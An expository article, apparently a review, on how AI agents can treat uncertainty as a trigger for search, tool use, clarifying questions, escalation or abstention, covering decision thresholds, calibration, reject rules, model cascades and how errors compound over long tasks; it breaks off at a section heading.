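# Abstention as a Trigger for Search, Tool Use and Escalation in AI Agents

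## What it means for a model to act on not knowing

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and generates new text piece by piece. It produces a fluent reply to almost any question, whether or not its training supplied the facts. The alternative is abstention, in which the model withholds an answer or action because it lacks what it needs, either by saying so or by passing the task on.

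In a simple chatbot, "I don't know" ends the exchange. The user avoids a false answer but gets nothing else. An agent can use tools to look for an answer. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted a definition of large language model (LLM) agents now common among developers: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool can be a search engine, a calculator, a company database, a second model or a form that sends a question to a person. For an agent, recognizing a gap in its knowledge can be a trigger, meaning the signal that makes it search, call a tool, escalate or ask instead of answering at once.

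*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this change through the literature. Older work computed a confidence score after the model had finished and used it to judge the output. Newer systems use the score to redirect the model while it is still working. The paper ranks an agent's possible responses to uncertainty, with abstaining lowest, diagnosing the cause next, and asking questions chosen to resolve it highest. This ranking suits requests that somebody can fulfil, but abstaining is still the best reply to a request that nobody can.

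### The loop of model, tool and result

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The developer writes a description of each tool and its inputs, which the model receives along with the user's message. The model then writes either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software, rather than the model, carries out the search or calculation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the longer conversation and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer, refuses, or reaches a limit.

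So on every pass, an agent must decide whether it has enough information to answer. It may stop too early and answer without information it needs, or it may over-search, which means continuing when further searching cannot improve the answer. Each pass also takes time and costs money. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the returned text, and gives typical use as one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

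According to the same page, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details of organizations that may have changed, but not for established facts, mathematics or creative writing. Developers' instructions can change which types of question lead to a search. The list does not include the model's confidence. A model can look up today's share price because share prices change, without assessing its own uncertainty, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether it searched because it recognized that it did not know the answer.

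### One request, five responses

Suppose an airline runs a customer service agent, and a traveller writes, "Move me to a later flight on Friday, and pick one that won't be delayed." The agent could guess and book the next departure after the traveller's current one, which is quick and may be right. It could search by opening the reservation and listing Friday's flights with free seats. If the fare rules are complicated, it could have a stronger, more expensive model calculate the price difference. Passing a question or decision to a stronger model, a specialist or a person is called escalation. The agent could also ask the traveller whether "later" means an hour later or the evening. Or it could stop, at least on the request for a flight that won't be delayed, because nobody can tell in advance which flights will run late.

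Each response except the guess suits a different part of the request, and the parts are easy to confuse. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures on a similar flight change. In one, the agent rightly asked about the traveller's preference but also asked for a ticket number it could have found in the airline's records, and the task stalled. In the other, the agent fetched the reservation and the available flights but never asked what "later" meant, and booked the wrong flight.

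### Sorting ignorance by its remedy

A model that lacks a fact should search for it, and one that lacks a skill should use a calculator, reason for longer or turn to a stronger model. If the request is unclear, the model should ask the user, and if the question has no answer, it should stop. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built the ConfuseBench test around much the same division. They made 650 cases whose cause of failure they could control. For missing facts, they removed some of the documents that a model needed and confirmed that it then failed. If a model failed a case even with the right documents, they counted it as missing skill. For unclear requests, they used questions that were already ambiguous or deleted key details from clear ones. The tested models then had to choose between retrieving documents, reasoning step by step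 and asking the user.

Qwen2.5-72B, the best of six models, picked the right remedy 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Always choosing "ask the user" would have scored about 38%, given the mix of cases, and some models came close to doing that. Llama-3-70B recognized 97% of the unclear requests, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those where it lacked the skill. For example, a model given a clear query about yoga classes in New York and an irrelevant document about London might ask whether the user meant London. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The confusion still matters, because a model that is right to doubt itself will choose the wrong remedy if it mistakes the cause.

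If an agent habitually treats missing information as a fault in the request, the harm depends on where that information can usually be found. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 individual steps from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and located the missing information in the outside world in 89.1% of cases and with the user in 10.9%. In that setting, at least, an agent that always asked the user would usually be asking someone who didn't have the information.

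An agent cannot choose its next step from a bare "not sure". In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that any method that reduces uncertainty to a single number has this problem, because an ambiguous request and a missing fact need different responses and the number doesn't distinguish them. They also describe sources of uncertainty that only agents face. A tool may return stale or contradictory results, in which case the agent should repeat or cross-check the query. An early mistake may have caused errors in later steps, in which case the agent should go back.

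Li and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the world. Their system writes several guesses at the user's goal and estimates how likely each next action is under each guess. Suppose there are two guesses and two possible actions. If the first action is certain under one guess and the second is certain under the other, the average over both guesses is an even split, which is one bit of uncertainty (the amount in a coin toss). All of it comes from not knowing the goal, so the agent should ask the user. If the two actions are instead equally likely under each guess, there is still one bit of uncertainty, but knowing the goal would remove none of it, so the agent should look something up. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, the system asks first, because what to look up may depend on the answer. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, the method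 completed 28.17% of τ-bench tasks, 4.57 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method. Part of that gain may come from another component, trained to write more informative questions.

Another way to check the sorting is to apply a remedy and see whether the uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification reduced Llama3-8B's measured uncertainty by 37% on ambiguous questions, and reduced it least on questions where the model lacked knowledge. Uncertainty still fell a little on those questions because a clearer question is easier for any model, so the categories partly overlap.

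An agent doesn't need to resolve every doubt before it acts. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that, for robots and programs that operate computers, a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it, but the same doubt may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible. For example, a slightly unsure agent might reasonably hold a seat for ten minutes but not cancel a ticket.

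### Calibration, ranking and two kinds of error

A system that acts on confidence needs a confidence score and a rule for when to act on it. Suppose a model answers ten factual questions closed-book, meaning using only what it learned in training. It gives five answers a confidence of 80% and the other five 40%. The rule, or gate, allows a search only when confidence falls below a threshold of 50%.

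| Stated confidence | Right without help | Wrong without help | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (five questions) | 4 | 1 (missed need) | Lets the answer stand |
| 40% (five questions) | 2 (false alarms) | 3 | Starts a search |

The model in this example is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is four times in five at 80% and two in five at 40%. However, as Lin and colleagues point out, a model that always states the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated and useless. Six of the ten answers here are right, so a model that gave each one 60% would also be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that number to decide which questions to search.

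Ranking ability is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the remaining 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Guessing and the constant 60% both score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration can also worsen without affecting ranking. If the model had stated 99% and 90% instead of 80% and 40%, it would be badly overconfident, but its AUROC would not change, and a gate set at 95% would start the same searches.

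The gate produces one missed need, where the model needed help but did not call for it, and two false alarms, where it called for help on questions it would have got right alone. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With the threshold above 80%, the gate searches on all ten questions, which leaves no missed needs but produces six false alarms. Below 40%, it never searches and misses all four needs. The best threshold depends on the time and money a search takes and the harm a wrong answer does.

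Published error rates need care because researchers divide by different totals. In this example, the gate missed one of the four questions that needed help, an error rate of 25%. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) instead measures "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a method judged the model able to answer. By that measure, the same mistake gives a rate of 20%, because it was one wrong answer among five questions judged answerable.

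*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes needing a tool from benefiting from it. A model needs a tool when its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The utility of a call is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative. For example, a search cannot help a model that already answers perfectly, and may lower its score. Need depends only on the model and the task. Utility is harder to estimate because predicting it also requires some knowledge of what the tool will return.

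### Early history

The best-known forerunners date from 2022 and 2023, and neither relied on the model's own doubt. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), studied retrieval, which means fetching documents for a model to read before it answers. They asked GPT-3 about people, places and works of varying fame. Reading a retrieved Wikipedia passage corrected its answer on 17% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. They therefore retrieved only when the subject of the question had few Wikipedia page views. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any system that didn't choose when to retrieve. They suggested that signals of the model's self-knowledge might improve the method. A few months later Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied a similar idea to the choice of model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost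 Reduction* (2026) treats FrugalGPT as the original cascade for commercial language models. In a cascade, a cheap model tries first, and a more expensive one follows if the result looks unreliable, whereas a router picks the model before any has answered. In FrugalGPT's worked example, which sorted news headlines by what they implied for the gold price, the small model GPT-J answered first. A separate, much smaller program scored the answer, and the system accepted any score above 0.96. Otherwise it called a model named J1-L, whose answers needed a score of only 0.37, and GPT-4 handled the remaining headlines.

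### What a self-aware model has to beat

A fair test compares a model that detects its own gaps with a guesser that has outside help, since outperforming an unaided guesser would be too easy. Developers can provide that help without requiring the guesser to detect its gaps, by building a system that searches before every answer or checks every answer afterwards, as the small scoring program did in FrugalGPT.

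Compulsory search is a serious rival to letting the model decide when to search. Wu and colleagues had seven models describe real people, places and things without search, with compulsory search, and with the decision left to the model. Compulsory search matched or beat the model's own decision for all seven. GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, scored 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it decided for itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching only where it helped would have scored 0.94, but those cases were picked in hindsight, which no deployed system has.

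*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes always searching as simpler to build but liable to hurt both efficiency and accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be slight. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of 500 questions, always retrieving did worse than never retrieving on two sets, by 13 questions on one and 3 on the other. On a third set, SQuAD, it raised accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2%. For factual questions, the main benefit of a gate that decides when to search may therefore be the searches it saves.

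Always asking the user is a much weaker policy than always searching. An agent can query a search engine on every request, but a traveller who must supply each ticket number and confirm each detail is doing the agent's work.

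## When asking for help beats guessing

An agent that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a rule for when to call for help, and it can base that rule on expected value. Let p be the probability that the model's own answer is right. Help fixes a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. A right answer scores V, a wrong one scores −L, and abstaining scores zero. Each call for help subtracts c from the score to account for the money, time or human patience it uses.

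### The threshold for calling

A model that answers alone can expect a score of pV − (1 − p)L, which is the same as p(V + L) − L. After a call it ends up right if it was right already and the help did no harm, or if it was wrong and the help worked. The chance of that is q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, and the expected score is q(V + L) − L − c. Calling therefore beats answering alone when (q − p)(V + L) is greater than c. Since q − p equals a − p(a + b), the condition becomes:

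p < (a − c/(V + L)) / (a + b)

V + L is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, so c/(V + L) is the penalty for making a call as a fraction of that difference. If a = 0.6, b = 0.1, V = L = 1 and c = 0.1, then c/(V + L) is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.55/0.7, or about 0.79.

Abstaining is better than answering without help when p(V + L) − L is negative, which means p is below L/(V + L). Here that threshold is 0.5.

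| Chance of being right alone (p) | Answer alone | Call for help | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |

When its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.79, a model without tools should answer, but a model with tools should call one first. A model that seeks help only when it would otherwise refuse to answer therefore seeks help too rarely. An instruction such as "search if you don't know" can cause this if the model treats 70% confidence as knowing.

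Rules for scoring abstention don't cover when to search. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions, with a penalty per error of 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. These targets equal L/(V + L) when a right answer earns one point. A model that followed such a target perfectly would abstain when it should, but deciding when to search also requires a and b, which the target doesn't include.

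### Calling compared with abstaining

Calling is better than abstaining when q is greater than (L + c)/(V + L). In the example, this threshold is 0.55. Since q equals 0.6 + 0.3p, it is at least 0.6, so calling is better than abstaining at every level of confidence.

That changes when the penalty for errors, L, is higher. If L rises to 3 and everything else stays the same, the agent should abstain when p is below 0.58, call between 0.58 and 0.82, and answer alone above 0.82. It should abstain when p is low because it would still be wrong too often after searching. If L rises to 9, calling is never the best choice, because q would have to exceed 0.91 and cannot exceed 0.9.

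These figures assume that the agent must answer once it has called. When L = 9 and p = 0.5, the agent is right 75% of the time after a call, and it would lose 1.6 points on average by always answering. If it could recognize the cases it would get wrong and abstain on those, it would gain 0.65 points on average instead. An agent therefore benefits from recognizing when it doesn't know the answer, both before and after a search. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a similar comparison throughout a model's reasoning, stopping the model as soon as the expected future reward falls below the value of abstaining.

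Using two thresholds to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing predates language models. In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Asking bothers a user less than an unwanted appointment does, but it is slower than making a wanted one, so it is the best choice only at intermediate probabilities. Because an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, Horvitz argued that the program should then require a higher probability before acting.

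### One hundred questions

A product has to handle many questions with an imperfect signal. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows the answers to 70, with a and b as before. The table compares five policies. The score in the last column adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer and 0.1 for each call.

| Policy | Calls | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
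| Never search | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Always search | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| Perfect gate | 30 | 88 | 73 |
| Gate that catches 80% of needs, with 20% false alarms | 38 | 83 | 62.2 |
| Gate that catches 50% of needs, with 30% false alarms | 36 | 76.9 | 50.2 |

Always searching fixes 18 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 7 of the 70 right ones. A perfect gate fixes the same 18 and spoils none. The better of the two imperfect gates searches on 24 questions that need it and 14 that don't, fixing 14.4 answers on average and spoiling 1.4. The weaker gate searches on almost as many questions, 36, but the model would have answered 21 of them correctly without searching. This gate is less accurate overall than always searching.

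Each missed need here loses 0.6 of a right answer, while each false alarm loses only 0.1, so a gate should lean towards calling. Even a gate with no false alarms would have to catch more than 61% of needs to be more accurate than always searching. The weaker gate saves 64 calls, but that makes up for its lower accuracy only if avoiding a call is worth more than about 0.13 of a right answer.

### The case for always searching, or for guessing and checking

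Always searching does not depend on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A gate based on confidence lets high-confidence errors through, while searching every time gives even those a chance of correction. If search did no harm (b = 0), searching every time would get 88 questions right, as many as the perfect gate, and the only reason to build a gate would be to save calls. This is a strong argument for always searching when the search engine is cheap and the model ignores irrelevant results.

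The argument weakens as calls become more expensive. With the values above, the calling threshold falls to zero once a call costs 1.2, more than the value of a right answer. A web search is unlikely to cost that much, but an hour of a specialist's time may. The argument also fails if search spoils more than about 26% of the right answers, because always searching would then get fewer questions right than never searching. Compulsory search can also hurt a better model. If the model knew 90 of the 100 answers, it would get 90 right alone but 87 with compulsory search, so a policy that helps one model can hurt its successor with the same search engine.

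The other alternative is to guess, check the answer and search only if it fails. A checker that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones gives 83 right answers, the same as the better gate. The 100 checks also lower the score, but with these numbers the system still beats always searching if the penalty per check is less than about 0.1, the penalty for a search. If checking were perfect and carried no penalty, the model's ability to detect its own gaps would add nothing. Some programming tasks come close to this, because a good set of tests exposes most wrong answers with little effort.

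A checker can be reliable on one set of questions and poor on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-14B. They had the model answer 2,000 TriviaQA trivia questions four times each, then trained an add-on to the same model to predict which answers were right. The system released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold of either 0.65 or 0.85, and otherwise abstained. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 30.9% of the time with the checker and 20.2% with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. Errors among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

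Terven and colleagues then applied the checker, without adjusting it, to 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. It still did better than the confidence filter, but it scored lower than a system that abstained on every question, because too many of the answers it released were wrong given the penalties used. The automatic grading required an exact match with a listed answer, so it may have marked some valid answers as errors. A partial human review did not overturn the TriviaQA result. The experiment never sent rejected answers to a search engine, so it tested only the checker, not a complete guess-and-check system.

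Another difficulty with checking facts is that the only good check may be a search, in which case guessing and then checking takes as much work as always searching. For actions, the check has to come before the action takes effect. For example, an airline's AI agent can draft a cancellation and have it reviewed before cancelling the ticket.

### Chow's rule

The abstention threshold comes from pattern recognition, the branch of computing that sorts inputs such as scanned characters into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a rule for rejecting uncertain cases. The system accepts the most probable class if its probability reaches a threshold and rejects the case otherwise. If the probabilities are exact, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections. According to Fumera, Roli and Giacinto's *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving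 Classification Reliability* (2000), rejected cases typically went on to a more sophisticated procedure, such as sorting by hand. Rejection therefore often triggered escalation, but the rule did not depend on how well that procedure worked.

In its general form, the rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. A hospital or an airline may be unable to measure both in the same units. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) considered two alternatives. The operator can fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, with a single cut-off on expected loss and, if necessary, a random choice among cases exactly at the cut-off. An operator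 who can't put a figure on the harm from an error can therefore still set a threshold, based on a target error rate or a target share of cases to answer.

The system doesn't need a precise probability either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If the threshold is 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The same is true of the threshold for calling, and mistakes close to it lose little. In the running example, a call improves the expected score by 1.1 − 1.4p, so skipping a worthwhile call loses 0.05 when p is 0.75 and 0.82 when p is 0.2. The largest losses occur when a model is highly confident on a question it will almost certainly get wrong.

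Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. If a system is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, no single threshold suits both. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested the idea on radar and optical images of English farmland, sorting points into five classes, including carrots, potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one, but the researchers tuned them on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds. An agent that is overconfident about medicine but not about geography might likewise need a higher calling threshold for medical questions.

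### When confidence alone is enough

Chow's rule depends only on the first model, but the value of calling a second model also depends on how good the second one is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for a two-model cascade. The system should call the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. In the notation used here, that is q − p > c/(V + L).

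Most cascades use the first model's confidence alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this works as well as the best rule if the cases where the first model is least likely to be right are also the ones where the second model offers the largest improvement. A second model with the same error rate on every input satisfies this condition. So does any helper with constant a and b, because the gain, a − p(a + b), then falls steadily as p rises. The threshold of 0.79 relies on a and b being constant.

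Holding a and b constant is convenient, but they can vary widely with real helpers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on an obscure question and search would fix a wrong answer only 5% of the time, with b still at 0.1. The expected gain in accuracy is 3.5 percentage points, less than the 5 points that would justify the call. On another question, the model has a 60% chance of being right and search fixes 60% of errors, for a gain of 18 points. A confidence gate would search on the first question before the second, even though search helps more on the second. The traveller who wants a flight that won't be delayed is an extreme case, because the agent is very unsure and no helper can do any better.

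Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three such failures with image classifiers. In the first, the second model was a specialist in dog breeds. The first model's confidence rule sent it uncertain pictures of all kinds, including many that the specialist classified less accurately than the first model did. In the second, they randomly labeled the training pictures in some classes, so neither model could learn those classes and passing the pictures on was a waste. In the third, common classes had ten times as many training pictures as rare ones, but the test contained equal numbers of each. The larger second model did better on the rare classes, but the first model's confidence did not reflect that.

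They then trained a small program to predict, from the first model's output, when the second model would be right and the first wrong. It did better than confidence alone in all three settings, but it added little when both models were generalists. In one version of the dog experiment, it learned quirks of its training data and did badly on new pictures.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested the same idea on eight language models and five sets of questions. It compared scores trained to predict whether the current model was right with scores trained to predict how much the next model would improve on it. When the scores were based on the text of the question and answer, predicting improvement made a two-model cascade 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than predicting correctness on four of the five sets, and made no real difference on the fifth. When the scores were based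 only on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the advantage was at most 0.6 points.

A confidence score can rank a model's errors well and still be a poor trigger for escalation. Low confidence can mean that the current model is wrong or that the question is hard for every model, and Bouchard also simulated scores to separate the two. All the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model's answers, far higher than that of real scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a score that reflected only the model's own errors gained 3.2 points over escalating the same number of questions at random. A score that mostly reflected shared difficulty did 1.8 points worse than random because it escalated questions that the later models also got wrong.

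### Where the numbers have to come from

The algebra shows how p, a and b combine but doesn't give their values, and nobody can read a or b from a product's logs. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that a log shows what happened after the agent made a call or after it skipped one, but never both for the same decision. When an agent searches and then answers correctly, the log doesn't show whether it would have been right without searching.

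Wu and colleagues ran the same questions with and without search and found that search improved 44% of the descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B needed help with and worsened 32% of those it already did well. Using those figures for a and b lowers the calling threshold from 0.79 to about 0.51, almost the same as the threshold for abstaining. The figures are rough substitutes, since an improved description may still contain errors and a worsened one may still be useful. Even so, whether a model should seek help well before it would refuse to answer depends on the quality of the help. With V and L equal, the calling threshold is higher than the abstention threshold only if a exceeds b by more than 2c/(V + L), which is 0.1 in the example.

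V and L are matters of judgement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. A wrong departure time does much less harm to someone planning a holiday than to someone already on the way to the airport, so an agent may need different thresholds for the same question.

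## How errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may still fail most of its long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. A flag that stops the agent at doubtful steps and calls for help can raise that probability. If the flag catches 80% of errors and the help fixes all of those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 82%.

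The flag will also stop the agent at some correct steps. If it stops the agent at 5% of these, each task will have about five needless pauses and 0.8 useful ones, or about six needless pauses for every error caught. That may be acceptable if a pause means a quick search, but not if a person has to answer each time. False alarms can also create errors, because help sometimes spoils a right answer. The table uses the rates from the last section's example, in which help fixed 60% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones.

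| Agent | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 10 | 36.6% |
| Flag catches 80% of errors, help fixes all of those | 2 | 81.9% |
| Same flag, help fixes 60% | 5.2 | 59.4% |
| Same flag and help, plus 5% false alarms, with help spoiling 10% of right steps | 10.15 | 36.1% |

In the last row, the flag does not reduce errors. Per 1,000 steps, the help it triggers removes 4.8 errors and adds about 5, because most of the steps it changes were already right. To be useful in a long task, a flag needs either very few false alarms or help that rarely introduces errors.

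*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same model to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If each step is right with probability p, the agent completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 346 at 99.8%. A flag that removes four in five errors therefore makes the feasible task about five times longer. The formula relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects an error.

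### Errors that cluster

How often an agent completes a task depends on how its errors are spread across runs, as well as on its step accuracy. If an agent makes errors at 1% of steps in 100-step runs, 99% of runs are error-free when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, but no run is error-free when each contains exactly one error.

Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps each. The simulator includes a planner that finds the shortest remaining route to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as right if it didn't make that route longer. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Errors were concentrated in some of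 the runs, so treating them as independent underestimated the share of runs without any.

Multiplying an agent's own confidence scores can instead overestimate its chance of getting every step right. Lin and colleagues also had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and state its confidence in each answer. This confidence differed from the model's accuracy by 16 to 20 percentage points on single questions, and by 36 to 53 points when they multiplied the four scores. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence on single questions accounted for about ten times as much of the gap as the correlation did.

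### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord tested a version of the constant-risk model on agents' results in software and research tasks. The tasks' length is measured by how long a person needs for them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of that time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The half-life is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 80% of 19-minute tasks.

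Later analyses found that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. They fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 for constant risk and below 1 for falling risk. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton obtained a shape of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord concluded in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life." With a shape of 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under constant risk, but it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

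*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the curve can also fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents do not become safer as they work. Suppose half the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and half carry 50%. The average risk in the first hour is 30%. After three hours most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 16%, although the risk within each task never changed. Ord had raised the same problem in a footnote to the original paper. If risk really falls during a task, designers should have the agent check early whether it needs help, but if tasks differ in difficulty, the agent should identify the hard ones and check throughout those.

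### Errors that lead to more errors

A language model reads its own earlier output before writing more, so a mistake can affect every later step. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate this effect. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the facts and the whole plan, so the task tested only how well the model executed the plan.

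The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on each new turn also fell as the runs went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, including when that total was wrong.

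To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

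Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. At least in simple arithmetic, self-conditioning is therefore less of a concern for the reasoning models that run most agents in late 2026 than for the models that showed it in 2025.

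Where self-conditioning occurs, flagging errors early reduces the total by more than the catch rate alone would, because each error caught also prevents some later ones. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first uncorrected error and 5% afterwards. An unaided agent averages about 2.5 errors in 100 steps. If a flag catches 80% of errors before they enter the history, and the help it triggers always corrects them, the average falls to about 0.27 uncorrected errors. That is a ninefold reduction, compared with fivefold if errors were independent.

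Reasoning also reduced the basic error rate. When Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers models could add in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, a flag that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would stop the agent about 600 times for each error it caught. As models improve, flags have to become more selective, or most of the stops they cause will be unnecessary.

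### Discarding doubtful steps

An agent can also respond to a flag by discarding the step and trying again, without a helper. If the agent uses the flag that catches 80% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of right steps, and redoes each flagged step until an attempt passes, about 0.21% of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance of getting 100 steps right is then 81%, almost as high as with perfect help, and the agent makes only 6% more attempts. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model lacks a fact, it may repeat the same error until the flag misses it, so it needs outside help.

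Sinha and colleagues tried related remedies. They had Gemma3-12B answer several times per turn and took the majority answer, which helped only slightly. They also told models to check and recompute the running total before each new turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

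The best remedy was to delete older turns, so that the model saw only the most recent ones. Shorter histories let it continue for longer without errors. But this method deleted right and wrong turns alike, and it worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed. An airline agent that deleted its early steps might lose the traveller's booking number, so it would have to delete only the doubtful steps, and it would need a record of which those were.

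### How a guess becomes a premise

Agents often lose that record when they pass a result from one step to the next. Suppose an airline agent reads an outdated page and concludes, with 60% confidence, that the last Friday flight leaves at 18:40. It writes only "last flight: 18:40" in its notes. It then chooses a connecting train, and it is 95% confident in that choice given the departure time. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. In the last section's example, an agent should call for help when its confidence is below 79%. At 57% the agent would check the flight time, but it doesn't, because its notes leave out the 60% and it compares only the 95% with the threshold.

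The same thing can happen over longer periods through an agent's memory. Lin and colleagues note that an agent that stores a low-confidence guess without its confidence level can later present the guess as fact. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the uncertainty attached to the result.

### SAUP and UProp: adding up inherited doubt

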